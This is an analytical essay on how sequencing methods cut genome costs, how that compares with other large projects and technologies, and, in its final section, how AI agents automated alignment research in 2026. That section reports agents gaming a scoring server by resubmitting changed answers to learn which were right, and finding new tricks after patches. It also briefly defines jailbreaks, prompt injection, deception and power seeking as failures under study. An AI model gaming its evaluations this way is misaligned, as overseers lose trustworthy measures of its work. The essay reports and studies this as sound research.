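Judging the project by the two late results applies a standard that it never adopted. Biologists lost little under the standard it did adopt, so the project could reasonably stop in 2003. Nurk and colleagues predict nearly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and only 99 of them, about half a percent, lie in the newly added sequence, which makes up 8 percent of the genome.

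The last row is the best evidence that better methods made the work cheaper, but the sequence never had its own budget. Congress funded a programme at a roughly agreed rate, and when sequencing became cheaper, the laboratories sequenced more. By April 2003 they had also produced drafts of the mouse and rat genomes, much sooner than most scientists had expected, and had mapped 3.7 million places where people's DNA differs, against a goal of 100,000.

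The finish date is harder to use as evidence about difficulty. The laboratories finished early the part of the genome that their methods could handle, and they covered 99 percent of the euchromatin, more than they had aimed for. The repetitive part took another 19 years and a different kind of machine. No number of additional 500-letter reads would have made it readable sooner. A 1990 estimate that all of a human genome would be read by 2005 would have been too optimistic.

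## The larger fall in cost after 2007

The cost of sequencing fell most after the Human Genome Project ended. According to NHGRI's records, sequencing a human-sized genome cost $7.1 million in October 2007 and $342,502 a year later. In between, the sequencing centres replaced most of their capillary machines with next-generation sequencers, which read millions of DNA fragments at once. The cost was $20,963 by January 2011 and $525 by May 2022.

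### Reading millions of fragments at once

Capillary sequencing requires a separate bacterial colony, reaction and capillary run for each read, so doubling the number of reads doubles all three. Covering the genome six times takes 36 million reads, or 375,000 batches of 96.

According to *Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome*, 454 Life Sciences released the first next-generation machine in 2005, and Solexa, which Illumina later bought, followed in 2006. These machines fix DNA to a surface and read all of it in parallel, as the 2010 review *Next Generation Sequencing* explains. Solexa's method, which Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman developed at Cambridge, came to dominate.

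In this method, a technician breaks the DNA at random into fragments a few hundred letters long and attaches a short, known sequence to each end. One tube holds fragments from the whole genome, and the method needs no bacteria. The technician then washes the fragments over a flow cell, a glass slide covered with short DNA strands that match the attached sequences. Because a single strand would glow too faintly for the camera to detect, an enzyme copies each fragment where it sticks, forming a cluster of about a thousand identical strands.

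Next, the machine washes an enzyme and altered versions of all four letters over the slide. As in Sanger's method, an altered letter stops the copying once it joins a strand, but here the block is removable. Each strand grows by one letter and stops. Each kind of letter has its own dye, so when the machine photographs the slide, the colour of each cluster shows which letter its strands have just gained. A chemical wash strips off the dyes and the blocks, and the cycle repeats. After 150 cycles the machine has a 150-letter read from every cluster. It needs no gel, because it records the letters in order as the strands grow.

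The reads are short because the strands in a cluster gradually fall out of step, which blurs the colours. If half a percent of them miss a letter in each cycle, 47 percent are still in step after 150 cycles but only 8 percent after 500.

The chemicals wash over the whole slide, so a run costs roughly the same whether the slide holds ten million clusters or a billion. Packing the clusters more densely therefore lowers the cost per letter. NHGRI changed its accounting to match, switching from the cost of a read, which it had tracked for capillaries, to a cost per letter calculated from the cost of a run, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

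NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010) compares capillary and next-generation sequencing machines. In 2004, a high-quality draft of a human-sized genome took 100 capillary machines three to four months and cost about $10 million. In 2010, one next-generation machine could sequence a human genome in about a week for about $20,000. Machine time fell more than a thousandfold, and the cost fell 500-fold.

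| Date of report | Assumed coverage | Cost per million letters | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 6 | $397.09 | $7,147,571 |
| January 2008 | 10 | $102.13 | $3,063,820 |
| April 2008 | 30 | $15.03 | $1,352,982 |
| October 2008 | 30 | $3.81 | $342,502 |
| January 2011 | 30 | $0.23 | $20,963 |
| January 2012 | 30 | $0.09 | $7,666 |
| April 2015 | 30 | $0.05 | $4,211 |
| October 2015 | 30 | $0.014 | $1,245 |
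| May 2022 | 30 | $0.006 | $525 |

The switch to new machines accounts for the smaller part of the fall. The price of sequencing a letter dropped 26-fold between October 2007 and April 2008, as those machines came into use. It then dropped about 175-fold by October 2011, while the centres kept using the same general kind of machine. In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand credit mainly the machines, but also the centres' better sample preparation and more economical use of chemicals. Similar refinements had cut the price on capillary machines by about a third a year, and parallel reading left much more room for them.

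### What the price per genome buys

NHGRI raised the coverage it assumes in its price per genome when the machines changed. It assumed sixfold coverage for the capillary machines, tenfold for the single report that used 454's machines, and thirtyfold from April 2008. Because of this increase, the price of a genome fell only 21-fold between October 2007 and October 2008, while the price of a letter fell 104-fold.

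More coverage is useful because shorter reads are harder to place and because a person's two copies of a chromosome may differ at any letter. At sixfold coverage, each copy gets three reads on average at a given letter, so by the random formula there is a 5 percent chance of missing a given copy there. At thirtyfold coverage, each copy gets 15 reads on average, and the chance is about one in 3 million.

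Although the higher coverage makes the fall look smaller, a change in the product makes it look larger. From January 2008, NHGRI calculates its price for a laboratory that already has a human reference sequence. A computer matches each read to the place in the reference that it fits best. If about half of the reads covering a position show a G where the reference has an A, the person probably inherited a G from one parent and an A from the other. The result is mostly a list of differences from the reference.

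Matching reads to an existing genome is much easier than assembling a genome from nothing. A given 20-letter sequence has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in a random genome of 3 billion letters, so even a 75-letter read is usually long enough to place, unless it comes from a repeat. Two overlapping 75-letter reads are far less useful for building the first sequence, because so many repeats are longer than the reads. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment".

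The short reads also lost some information. By 2004, capillaries and clones could be used to study large rearrangements of DNA, in which thousands of letters are missing, repeated or reversed, but doing so was too expensive. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand say that short reads made these rearrangements harder to study, even though the data were cheaper.

As in the capillary years, NHGRI's price leaves out assembly and finishing. It also leaves out aligning the reads to the reference, finding the differences and interpreting them. The project's own product is better compared with a high-quality genome assembled from long reads, which Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put at about $20,000. A finished sequence cost $20 million to $25 million in 2006, so the cost fell by a factor of roughly 1,000, while NHGRI's price fell by a factor of more than 20,000 over a similar period.

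### The programme for a $1,000 genome

After the project ended, NHGRI started a ten-year grant programme to make sequencing radically cheaper. The aim was to cut the cost 100-fold in five years and another 100-fold in the five years after that, according to Schloss, in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*. Jeffery Schloss directed the programme. From NHGRI's starting price of $10 million, this meant a $100,000 genome by about 2009 and a $1,000 genome by about 2014. (The institute's own cost reports put the price at $20.4 million in April 2004, so the task was about twice as hard as the round figures suggest.)

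The grants went to universities and companies, for projects that ranged from miniaturising the Human Genome Project's methods to reading DNA as it passes through a tiny hole. NHGRI set timelines and milestones and expected some projects to fail. Of the 67 investigators it funded between 2004 and 2013, 35 had never had an NIH research grant. In 2009 it awarded about $19 million to ten projects, roughly a sixth of what it gave its sequencing centres that year.

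The first target was met on time, with the cost at $70,333 in October 2009. The second was met late, as the cost was still $5,731 in October 2014 and did not fall below $1,000 until February 2019. Illumina dates the $1,000 genome to 2015, only a year late, but its date is for its newest machines, whereas NHGRI's figures are averages over its centres.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the programme caused. Schloss writes that it helped to fund versions of virtually all the commercial technologies now in use. Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, also credit NHGRI with seeding much of the progress, which they put at a more than millionfold fall in cost per letter in about 12 years. (NHGRI's figures for September 2001 to January 2014 give a little over 100,000-fold.) But 454 and Solexa had machines on the market within two years of the first grants, so the ideas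 behind them must predate the programme. The programme may well have sped up their improvement, and its influence is clearer on the long-read machines that came later.

In NHGRI's August 2007 announcement *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster*, Schloss expected "several successful and complementary technologies". Instead, Illumina came to dominate short-read sequencing. By early 2013 NHGRI had stopped collecting separate figures for 454 and for SOLiD, another competitor, because Illumina's machines produced nearly all the data.

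### Why the curve flattened

The fall in cost had already slowed once before 2015. The price was $7,666 in January 2012 and still $4,211 in April 2015. It then fell by two-thirds in three months, when the centres began to use Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines working side by side. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the chemistry hardly changed and the gain came from running more reactions in parallel.

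From October 2015 to May 2022 the price fell by a factor of 2.4, or about 12 percent a year, compared with a third a year in the capillary period. Had it kept pace with Moore's law, the trend by which computing power doubles every two years, it would have fallen almost tenfold. The fall was also uneven, and in November 2018 a genome cost $1,392, more than it had three years earlier.

Nobody has shown why. One likely reason is that NHGRI's price includes labour, sample preparation, equipment and overheads, which denser flow cells do little to reduce. These items hardly mattered when a genome cost $1 million, but they could be a large part of the total at $1,000.

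Illumina's market position may be another reason. The company controlled about 80 percent of the sequencing market in 2022, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022), and a dominant seller has less need to pass on its savings. Illumina's price was then about $600 per genome, and the company was promising $200 with its new NovaSeq X. Rivals have since offered even lower prices, which fits this explanation, but better machines would also have lowered prices without any change in competition.

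The end of the curve is also weak evidence, because the centres were sequencing very little by then. They produced about 13,000 genomes' worth of data in the three months to November 2020, counting 90 billion letters per genome. In each of the last two reports, for February and May 2022, the figure is about 23 genomes. Centres that produce so little cannot spread their fixed costs over many genomes and have little reason to buy new machines. The $525 price may therefore be a poor guide to what a large laboratory was paying by then.

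### Prices in 2025 and 2026

NHGRI's series ends in May 2022, and the newer prices come mostly from the companies that sell the machines. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025) gives a price of about $200 for August 2025. Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026) reports that Element Biosciences announced a machine in February 2026 that it said could deliver a genome for $100. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced the lowest price in October, $60 for a genome at thirtyfold coverage, but did not break down what that covers. Illumina (2026) lists a higher price, $395 including consumables and analysis, for a version that recovers more of the long-distance information that short reads lose.

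Most of these prices are not directly comparable with NHGRI's curve, which includes labour and overheads. They also assume a busy machine. Ultima's largest machine costs $1.25 million and can sequence 60,000 genomes a year, according to an earlier announcement by Ultima Genomics (2026). Spread over three years, as NHGRI spreads the cost of equipment, the machine adds $7 to each genome at full capacity. For a laboratory that sequences 1,000 genomes a year, it adds $417.

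Flow cells have the same effect. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* reports a flow cell cost of €2,060 per patient on Illumina's largest format, which is 84 percent of the cost of all consumables. With a less efficient flow cell, the cost per patient could reach €65,500.

Producing a genome that a doctor can use costs much more than sequencing it. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* cites a full cost of about $3,400 for a clinical test, including equipment, data storage and staff to interpret the result. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, a systematic review, found costs of about £2,100 to £4,400 per genome in 2024 prices, though the studies behind those figures predate the cheapest machines. If sequencing accounts for $200 of a $3,400 test, making it free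 would lower the cost of the test by only 6 percent.

### Too late for the project

The cost curve is often used to illustrate what new methods did for the Human Genome Project, but it begins in September 2001, after the project had published its draft. By March 2003, a month before the project ended, the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen from $95.3 million to $53.8 million, a factor of 1.8. By May 2022 it had fallen by a factor of about 180,000 since September 2001. The first next-generation sequencing machine went on sale two years after the project finished.

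Waiting for those machines would not have been enough either. If the laboratories had put off human sequencing until October 2008, they could have bought thirtyfold coverage for about $340,000, but they would have had a billion or so short reads and no reference to place them on. Repeats had troubled Celera with reads of 500 letters, and would have caused much more trouble with reads of 75 or 100. The laboratories would still have needed maps and clones to get a sequence of the same quality, and these were a large part of the cost of the first one. Wetterstrand and LoTempio make the same point about the whole cost curve, arguing that later genomes were cheap because they relied on an expensive first reference.

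Long reads now let researchers assemble a human genome without a reference. But Pacific Biosciences did not sell its first long-read machine until 2011, eight years after the Human Genome Project ended, and its early reads had far more errors than its later ones.

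## What the method changes had in common, and how often projects get such help

The method changes differed in size, origin and the step of the work they improved. The table compares the main ones, including two that came after the project ended. Its third column refers to the National Research Council committee that drew up the 1988 plan.

| Change | Who introduced it | Did the 1988 committee expect it? | Effect on cost | What stayed slow |
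|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLP markers to microsatellites | Academic geneticists, then Généthon | Not this method | No price record; from 403 markers to 5,826 | Physical mapping |
| Yeast clones (YACs) to bacterial clones (BACs) | Mapping laboratories | Not this method | No price record | Supplying and checking clones |
| Flat gels and checking by eye to capillaries and quality scores | ABI; Phil Green's group | Automation in general | From 50 cents to under 9 cents per finished letter, 1998–2002, with help from larger centres | Finishing |
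| Finishing each clone in turn to drafting first | Waterston and Sulston; the public centres in 1998 | No | None, but an earlier draft | Finishing |
| Clone map to whole-genome shotgun | Celera | Thought it unworkable | Small, since maps and clones were under 10 percent of the cost by Green's estimate | Repeats and finishing |
| Capillaries to next-generation machines | 454, Solexa, Illumina | Not this method | From $7.1 million to $525 per genome, 2007–2022 | Assembly without a reference |
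| Short reads to long reads | Pacific Biosciences, Oxford Nanopore | Not this method | Roughly 1,000-fold, compared with a finished sequence in 2006 | A few very long repeats |

Only one of the method changes that arrived in time for the project has a price figure, and that price fell for several reasons. The committee predicted the overall fall in price fairly closely, but it was much less successful at predicting what would cause it. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* reports that advisers warned the agencies not to specify in their five-year plans which technologies laboratories had to use. The plans therefore set targets and left the methods open, but the first plan was still out of date within three years.

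### Conditions that helped

Laboratories could replace a method without changing the goal, because a genome has a fixed number of letters and a letter counts the same whether it is read on a gel or in a capillary. NHGRI and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for most of the human sequencing, agreed to credit a laboratory only with letters that had an estimated error rate of one in 10,000 or better and that it had put in a public database. Laboratories had been leaving different items out of their reported costs, so NHGRI staff had them all include chemicals, labour, machines and overheads. Guyer and colleagues say that knowing the true costs was a very strong driver of the fall in price. They worked at the institute that introduced the rule, so they may overrate its effect, but a laboratory could hardly have known that it was expensive without comparable figures.

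Checking a sequence was also much cheaper than producing it. In the spring of 1997 NHGRI picked two finished clones at random from each pilot project and sent the machine files to two other laboratories, which reassembled the sequence and counted the differences from the published version. In a second round the checkers also resequenced the doubtful places. They found 120 single-letter discrepancies in 1.59 million letters, about one in 13,000, better than the required one in 10,000.

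The work was easy to divide because sequences from different laboratories can be joined where they overlap. One laboratory sequenced the bacterium *E. coli*, two sequenced the worm, and many groups, mostly European, divided up the chromosomes of baker's yeast. All three arrangements produced a complete genome. A mistake on one chromosome also did not affect the others, so laboratories could publish a draft and correct it later.

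One project can't show that all of these conditions were necessary, but physical mapping offers a comparison within it. The mappers had a countable goal and divided the genome by chromosome, but they had no easy way to check their work. A yeast clone that joined DNA from two chromosomes looked sound until somebody tested it. Guyer and colleagues write that progress was harder to track in physical mapping than in genetic mapping or sequencing, and in 1994 an international group had to propose standards for reporting the maps. This suggests that easy checking mattered more than a countable goal or a good division of labour.

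There is only partial evidence that mapping and finishing, which relied on skilled people, fell least in price. Finishing took about a third of the $450 million spent on drafting and finishing the first sequence. NHGRI estimated that in 2006 it still made up between 30 and 44 percent of the cost of a finished genome, so it had become cheaper about as fast as the rest of the work. The large gap opened after 2007, when the price of reading a genome against a reference fell far more than the price of assembling one from nothing.

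Mapping was a small expense that caused long delays, but a small expense can become the largest one when the other steps get cheaper. *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, by Jeffery Schloss, puts the cost of a clone map for a mammal in 2002 at $1.5 million to $2 million. That was 2 to 3 percent of the $61 million that the raw reads for one genome then cost. By October 2008 the reads cost about $340,000, so a map at the 2002 price would have cost four to six times as much as the reads.

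### The technology grants as bets

NIH paid for new methods throughout the project, which was unusual for it at the time. Some officials feared that its ordinary review panels would treat technology as something laboratories worked on in their spare time, so NIH set up a separate panel for genome research.

Funding the production centres carried the least risk. Schloss explains that the centres rarely invented methods, but took ones that worked only acceptably well and made them reliable on a large scale by standardising recipes, adding robots and telling manufacturers what was wrong with their machines. Even this was difficult, because changing one step of a working production line disrupts its output. The geneticist Richard Myers recalled that a centre needed a development group almost separate from production but close enough to know which step was slowing it down.

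In 1994 and 1995 NIH also invited proposals to improve the existing sequencing method, mainly through automation, smaller volumes and cheaper chemistry. Its riskiest grants went to researchers trying to replace that method. Some hoped to read DNA with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. Others tried mass spectrometry, which weighs fragments, or hybridisation, which shows which short known sequences stick to the unknown one. A fourth group tried to read the letters as DNA passed through a tiny hole, or nanopore. None of these methods produced the human sequence of 2003.

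Calls for proposals between 1988 and 1995 led to grants for 68 investigators, 28 of whom had never had NIH research funding. NIH wanted physicists, chemists and engineers, but an outsider could perfect a method for a problem that biologists had already solved another way. Staff therefore encouraged these applicants to find a biologist who could describe the experiments the method would make possible.

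Schloss follows several of the riskier grants to a commercial product.

| Original idea | NIH grant | Product on sale | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading DNA with an atomic force microscope (Edward Cox) | 1991 | 2013, as a machine for mapping long DNA molecules | 22 |
| Reading DNA through a nanopore (David Deamer and Daniel Branton) | 1995 | 2015 | 20 |
| Reading single DNA molecules on a tiny device (Stephen Quake) | 1997 | 2008 | 11 |

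Cox's project did not lead to a sequencing machine. He had to stretch DNA out to put it under the microscope, and he and his colleagues became interested in the stretching itself. One of their students founded a company based on this work, and researchers now use its machines to check the long-range order of new genome assemblies. The grant led to a useful tool, but it was not what Cox had proposed and it came too late for the Human Genome Project.

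All three products arrived after 2003. Schloss concludes that the innovations that helped the project in the short term were gradual and came from the production centres, while most of the radical ones matured after the project had ended. If the lags in the table are typical, a programme with a 15-year schedule would have had to fund radical methods in its first few years to benefit from them, and they might still have arrived too late.

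The failure rate is unknown. Schloss chose his stories to illustrate good outcomes, and they cover only a few of the investigators. Guyer and colleagues write that NIH staff expected many of the individual efforts to fail. For that reason, grants ran for three years by default, compared with five at most NIH institutes, and staff could move the money sooner.

### How often large projects go well

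Large projects usually cost more than their planners expect. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reviews projects that typically cost a billion dollars or more, such as railways, dams, tunnels and computer systems. Nine out of ten went over budget. Overruns of up to 50 percent after inflation were common, and the record had not improved in 70 years. Preliminary results put the average delay on dams at 45 percent. The Human Genome Project finished more than two years early, and accounts of its cost range from 10 percent under budget to slightly over. Either way, it did much better than most of these projects.

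But this comparison does not show that new methods were the reason, since a project can also meet its budget because the budget was generous or because its managers cut the scope. The economist Albert Hirschman made a more relevant claim in 1967. Drawing on 11 development projects, he argued that planners underestimate both how difficult a project will be and their own ability to solve problems, and that the second error typically makes up for the first. He called this the Hiding Hand, because it hides the difficulties from people who would otherwise never start.

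Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the claim on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries, completed between 1927 and 2013. They compared construction costs and first-year use, such as railway passenger numbers, with their forecasts. If Hirschman was right, use should typically have exceeded its forecast by more than costs exceeded theirs. On average, costs were 39 percent over the forecast and use was 10 percent under it. Of the 327 projects with both figures, only 22 percent fitted Hirschman's pattern. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45 percent more than planned but drew 90 percent more traffic.

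The test is somewhat harsh. It counts the other 78 percent as the opposite pattern, so a project that ran slightly over budget and met its traffic forecast exactly would count against Hirschman. It also measures success narrowly, by first-year use, although projects that started below forecast tended to stay there.

Lavagnon Ika, one of Flyvbjerg's critics, surveyed the supervisors of 161 World Bank projects and got a very different result. He found high costs combined with low benefits in only 3 percent of the projects, and Hirschman's pattern four times as often. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, objects that Ika relied on the supervisors' memories of their own projects. He also objects that Ika counted four points of a seven-point scale as success, so random answers would have produced a 57 percent success rate. These are serious objections, and the two researchers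 disagree about how often projects go badly, but in both sets of data unexpected ingenuity rescued only a minority. Ika's share, about 12 percent, is lower than Flyvbjerg's.

It is also doubtful that the genome project belongs in that minority. Its planners' forecast already assumed better methods, so they were not inventing solutions to difficulties they hadn't expected. A railway also has less scope for new methods than a sequencing laboratory, because it can't replace its tunnelling technique several times before it opens.

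Regulation may be a closer parallel. Companies sometimes find a much cheaper way to comply with a new rule than regulators predicted. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call this extremely important, but they say regulators are too optimistic about as often as they are too pessimistic.

### How fast technologies usually get cheaper

Price records give a more direct estimate of how much new methods lower costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the costs and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data up to some past year, then comparing it with what happened.

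Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output to date doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, came close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially, so total output doubles at regular intervals. The difference matters for policy because producing more would make a technology cheaper sooner under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

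Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined cost data for 66 technologies and found a statistically significant fall in cost for 53. The median decline among those 53 was about 7 percent a year. Costs fell by more than 12 percent a year for only five. Four of these were electronic hardware, such as transistors and hard disks, and the fifth was DNA sequencing, which fell fastest, by about 57 percent a year. But the sequencing data begin in 2001, so they mostly cover the years after the Human Genome Project.

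The fall in price during the project's own years looks less extreme. A finished letter cost between $1 and $2 in 1988 and nine cents in 2002, a fall of 16 to 20 percent a year, and somewhat more after inflation. That is faster than 48 of the 53 improving technologies and slower than the electronics. At 7 percent a year, the price would have fallen less than threefold over the same 14 years, and the human sequence alone would still have cost more than $1 billion in 2002. The planners of 1988 were therefore counting on unusually fast improvement, and the price fell almost as fast as they had planned.

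Farmer and Lafond found that costs fell most erratically for the technologies where they fell fastest. The yearly change in the cost of DNA sequencing varied so much that in a year one standard deviation worse than average, the cost would have barely fallen. A forecaster who relied on a few good years could easily have been wrong by a large factor.

Nuclear power is a long programme that did not deliver its expected savings. The first commercial plant opened in 1956. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, and the cost of the electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three. Solar cells, another new energy technology of the 1950s, became much cheaper. They were first used practically in 1958, on a satellite, and by 2013 solar modules cost about 2,330 times less per watt than in 1956.

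Part of the rise in nuclear costs probably paid for safety. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer raised the price of both nuclear power and coal. Reactors also lack some features that helped the genome project. The required standard rose while the industry was building, and builders can't release a draft reactor and correct its errors later, as the genome project did with its draft sequence. These differences fit the list of conditions above, but I know of no study that has tested the list against other programmes.

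### The problem of choosing examples

People cite the Human Genome Project because it went well. Someone arguing that hard technical problems turn out easier than expected will choose it or solar power, and someone arguing the opposite will pick nuclear power, but neither choice shows how often each outcome occurs. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein illustrate the error of generalizing from such cases with successful entrepreneurs. Even if most of them are very optimistic, it doesn't follow that optimism leads to success, because most people whose businesses failed may have been just as optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein could have filled a paper with cases like the Great Belt bridge, and it would have seemed to confirm Hirschman.

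The same error can occur in an account of a single project. Microsatellites are more appealing to write about than yeast clones, and so is the price of reading a DNA letter compared with the price of finishing a genome. An account that includes only the appealing examples will make new methods look more dependable than they were.

The price records have a similar weakness. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production figures, which excluded any technology that never reached the market. Farmer and Lafond then dropped the 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, because they wanted to study improvement. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the rates for the other 53 come only from technologies that got cheaper, so they are too optimistic as a forecast for one that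 might not.

A fair comparison would start from a list of large research programmes that began with a budget and a measurable goal, chosen without regard to how they ended. The infrastructure data include no such programmes, and the price records cover products only once they exist. The list would also need programmes that funders abandoned early, which are the hardest to find because they left the fewest records.

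## Method changes in alignment research so far

One step of alignment work appears to have become much cheaper in 2026. AI agents can now search for a training method that reduces a fault in an AI model, provided researchers already know how to measure the fault, and an hour of an agent's work costs far less than an hour of a researcher's. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which also makes the Claude models the agents run on.

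### From human ratings to AI feedback

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. This training alone doesn't make the model do what its users want, so developers train it further, and much practical alignment work happens at this later stage. In the method that became standard around 2022, people picked the better of two answers to the same question. Developers trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the first to give answers that the second rated highly. Meta's Llama 2-Chat took over 1.4 million such comparisons, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

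In late 2022, Anthropic's researchers gave part of this work to a model. They wrote a list of principles and had the model pick whichever answer fitted them better, though people still judged how helpful the answers were. Other developers soon used AI feedback too. A model can compare two answers in seconds, so each rating probably became much cheaper. But people still have to write the principles and check whether the model applies them sensibly, much as people still had to do the finishing after capillary machines made reads cheaper.

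### Agents as researchers

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether agents, language models that can write and run programs, look at the results and keep working for hours without a person guiding each step, could also do some of the research. The company announced an early study on 14 April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), and Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the details in their report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

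The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for the problem people may face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Its result is compared with the teacher's and with what it would achieve if trained on correct labels. The score is the fraction of the gap between those two that it closes. If the teacher gets 60 percent of the test questions right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct labels, then a strong model that gets 75 percent has closed 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

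Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 at best. Nine agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents were probably no cheaper than the two people, who would have cost $16,800 if they each worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study. The agents got a much better result for similar money, but they were free to invent methods, while the two people only tuned existing ones.

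Part of the gain did not carry over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions, but another method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not extracted enough information from the larger model.

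The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics question was often the correct one. Others exploited the scoring server's unlimited submissions by changing one answer, resubmitting, and using the change in score to learn whether the new answer was right. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the first.

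### Ten known failures

Chen and his co-authors published the larger study in August 2026. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The ten failures they chose were sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user), jailbreaks (cleverly worded requests that get round a model's refusals), deception, hallucination, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

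For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result to all five. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce this.

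The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On each, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed, so a model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 had closed half of it. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53 percent. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

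Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they generally held up in Petri, an open-source auditing tool that runs simulated conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. In a separate run, 12 agents worked for a week on each of two larger models and reduced all ten failures at once.

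Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had published on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents also had many more attempts, with roughly 150 methods for each failure against about four human ideas. If the two groups' ideas had been equally good, the best of 150 would still have beaten the best of four about 97 percent of the time. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is.

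In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents' lead depends heavily on whether they are compared with the average researcher or the best one. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six researchers closed an average of 20 percent. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that one researcher closed roughly 60 to 70 percent of the gap on a first attempt.

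In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But both sets of agents had read the same published research and mostly refined what they found there. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published technique. In a single sycophancy run without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap, compared with 29.4 percent with the survey.

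### What the search cost

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. The $4 covers only the fees for running Claude, not the processors that train the models. The $22 an hour in the April study included computing, so it is fairer, but it comes from a different problem and an older Claude model. The table applies both rates to one failure and assumes that all five agents worked throughout.

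| Work on one failure | Hours | Cost at $4 an hour | Cost at $22 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, until they passed the best human idea | 32 | $128 | $704 | |
| Agents, full 48-hour search | 240 | $960 | $5,280 | |
| Human ideas, about four per failure | up to 34 | | | up to $5,100 |

The agents beat the best human idea for between a fortieth and a seventh of what the human ideas cost. At the higher rate, a full search cost about as much as the human ideas. These figures exclude the work of choosing and checking the benchmarks, which people did beforehand. That work was essential because methods the agents optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise. Wen and colleagues had already concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

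Anthropic claimed a much larger efficiency gain from a test on one of its own models. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and could do so only by creating training data. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, against 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that ratio counts training examples, the production procedure uses at least 30 million.

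However, the two procedures do different jobs. Production training has to cover far more than ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the Petri score itself, whereas Chen and colleagues held Petri out as an independent test in their main experiments. The low price covers only the last part of the work, as it did for the $1,000 genome, which relied on an existing reference sequence.

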